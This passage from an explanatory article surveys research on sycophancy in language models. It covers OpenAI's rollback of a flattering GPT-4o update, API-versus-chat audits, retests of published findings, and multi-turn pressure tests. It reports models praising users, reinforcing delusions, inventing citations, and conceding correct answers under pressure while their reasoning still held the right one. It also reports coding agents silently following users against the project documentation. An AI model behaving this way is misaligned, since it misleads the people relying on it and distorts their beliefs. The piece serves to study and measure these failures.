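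OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase before some releases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

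This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it gives no measurements of how much each change contributed. It is still unusually direct evidence that the approval of users in the A/B test could not guard against sycophancy, because they tried a more sycophantic model and preferred it.

### The same model through two interfaces

Most researchers test models through an API, a direct connection that lets a program send thousands of prompts. Ordinary users work through a chat interface, which can add its own instructions, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether results from one apply to the other. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both, using API versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating how the chat models behave.

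Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grandiose ideas or pseudoscience. Each of 14 opening messages started a 20-turn conversation in each of the four combinations of model and interface, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message by hand for the chat interface. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or praising the user, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

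ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in the chat interface. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the chat interface is always safer or always less safe.

In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

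Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same 14 openings from mid-August. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the proportions had reversed, though the model's name was the same. ChatGPT-4o's results had hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in testing procedure caused the reversal. More likely, OpenAI changed the model or the way it was served.

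The direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact ratios. The two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for overall harmful and helpful behaviour), and the simulated user's messages depended on the assistant's earlier replies, so conversations that began identically could soon diverge. "Sycophancy" here meant mainly overt praise, and no conversation involved a document that could settle a dispute. Still, a company that tested its travel assistant in August has some reason to test it again in October if a hidden change can reverse behaviour this thoroughly.

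The researchers used temporary chats, which exclude the memory of earlier conversations that real products can draw on. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 users to measure how such context affected overly affirmative replies. Profiles built from users' memories had the largest effects, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even artificial context unrelated to the user produced a 15% increase in Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI had said of GPT-4o that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

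### Fifty findings re-tested

Models change so often that a failure reported in a paper may disappear within a few releases. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the effect remained.

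| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Fabricating citations; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinations in niche domains; invented software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference |

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and looked for every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the results, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' rate of invented references as at or near zero.

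A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a fitted rate of one fake citation in ten would still count as "expired". Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models, which is consistent with the audit described earlier, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than half its references. Fan and colleagues also found that real references don't always support the claims attached to them, even when the model has search.

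The result on challenges is encouraging for the employee's assistant, but a model that has learned to withstand "Are you sure?" may still follow a user who names a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, often followed the user's wrong answer when Shapira and colleagues made it answer hard questions with a single letter.

Press coverage has simplified these results. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", 2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, lists a growing tendency to agree with the user among the failures that got worse. The finding that strengthened was the narrower one that models give more praise to work the user likes. For example, a model might judge the same draft more favourably after its author says they are proud of it. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy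 and deception expired, including the one closest to factual sycophancy. The headline also overstates the progress on fabrication, because invented package names and hallucinations in niche domains, which would include a company's travel policy, have only weakened.

### Holding a position across releases

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, used new tests instead of repeating old ones and also found that newer models resist pressure better. One test put 38 models through four-turn scenes in which a user insisted with growing contempt that 5 × 9 = 54, begged for a backdated doctor's note, wanted praise for quitting a job to trade shares, or asked for a cheerful email after mentioning a dying parent. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Only the multiplication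 scene tests a fact, so the averages mix factual sycophancy with other behaviors.

A second test used 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked 45 models each question neutrally and then as a statement ending in "right?", and measured how much more often they endorsed an option when the statement favored it. The table shows the effect in the early and late releases of three model families.

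| Family | Early releases | Late releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 points | −28 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points |

When the user ended the sentence with "right?", older models agreed more than with the neutral question, and newer ones agreed less. Parikh describes the drop as resistance, but a model that rejects Luna because the user said "right?" is still letting the wording change its answer. A perfectly independent model would score zero. When the sentence ended in "maybe?" instead, all 45 models agreed more than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Part of that increase may be reasonable, since "maybe" makes the claim weaker and easier to accept.

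The experiment most like the travel policy involved coding agents, which read and edit files in a software project. The user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted, and Parikh counted how often the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along silently in six replies each, while OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did all six times. All of these were recent systems that could read the documentation, so the general improvement across releases has not reached every product.

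Six replies are too few to rank the agents precisely. An agent that went along silently a third of the time would have about a 9% chance of never doing it in six independent attempts ((2/3)⁶). The surrounding software also mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along in all six replies in OpenCode, an independent agent program, but in only three of six in Google's own program.

*Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) used a model to play a mistaken user who adapted its arguments for up to 25 turns. All seven models tested, including four production systems, conceded more often as the conversation grew longer. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with concessions. In models whose written reasoning was available, the reasoning often still contained the correct position when the reply conceded, which suggests that the model had not simply lost the answer.

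This can be true even if models now rarely give in to a single challenge. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of giving in at each turn, independently of the others. After one turn, 97% of conversations are still correct. After 25 turns, the share that has given way at some point is

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.53

A test with only one challenge would make the model look almost immune to pressure. Few employees will argue about a hotel limit for 25 turns, but a person who keeps returning to the same mistaken belief in a long conversation may apply similar pressure.

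The other report, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), concerns climate science. It describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established facts after users pushed back. Queen and Zou's verdict of "expired" may therefore not hold for every subject or every form of pushback.

### What users can notice

The employee can check a suspicious citation by opening it. If the assistant answers "$200" and the linked page lists $180, the employee can see the error. An invented reference is even easier to catch, because a search for it finds nothing.

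Many people don't look up the references that AI assistants give them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research archives and estimated conservatively that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Hallucinated citations increased after language models were widely adopted, and the increase was strongest in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. This is consistent with the near-zero rates in the newest models, since authors in 2025 used older ones. The errors got past authors and often editors, although anyone could have found them by looking up the reference.

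Users have even less reason to check the source when the assistant agrees with them. An employee who believes the limit is $250 and reads "Yes, it's $250" seems to have independent confirmation. The answer matches what they expected, so it doesn't prompt them to check the policy, and they can't see that the assistant would have said $180 if they had asked a neutral question.

Experiments on advice about personal conflicts, published by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in March 2026, suggest that users may reward sycophancy. Sina's *《科学》重磅：当AI变得谄媚，我们失去了什么？* (2026) reports that sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effect may be weaker for facts that users can look up, since they can't check advice about a quarrel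 against a document. The result is consistent with the case of GPT-4o, whose testers liked the more sycophantic version.

A user can partly make up for this by asking the question again without stating a belief, as in the neutral condition of a controlled experiment. The employee can open a new conversation, with memory off, and ask "What is the hotel limit?" without mentioning $250. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the employee can check both against the policy page. This takes a few seconds, but only someone who already doubts an answer that confirmed what they thought would think to do it.

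### Old results and hidden causes

Audits become outdated while researchers are still writing them up. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study evaluating it appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated a model at least a year old. Such results can still describe the product someone used at the time, which matters in a court case about an old filing, but they are a poor guide to what a company should buy now.

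Repeating a test across model releases helps, but the results can be hard to interpret. Parikh notes that public test questions can enter training data, so a model may improve on them without improving elsewhere. Older models tested today may also run under different settings than they did at release. Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and methods at once, so a trend across releases can't show which change made them less likely to give in to users. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o after a period of lawsuits and public criticism. Kirgis and colleagues reasonably infer that company policy influences such behaviour, but their audit could not identify which change in training or instructions reduced the sycophancy.

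The causes of a single wrong answer are just as hard to see from outside. If the employee's assistant confirms $250, the search may have returned an old policy, a stored note may have repeated the employee's belief, or the model may have read the right figure but deferred to the employee. An auditor can open the cited page and put the neutral question to the assistant from a fresh account. If it also answers $250 from the old policy, the employee's belief was not needed to produce the error. If it repeatedly answers $180, something about the employee's message or history probably changed the result. An auditor would need the developer's logs of the query, the retrieved text and the memories to find out what.
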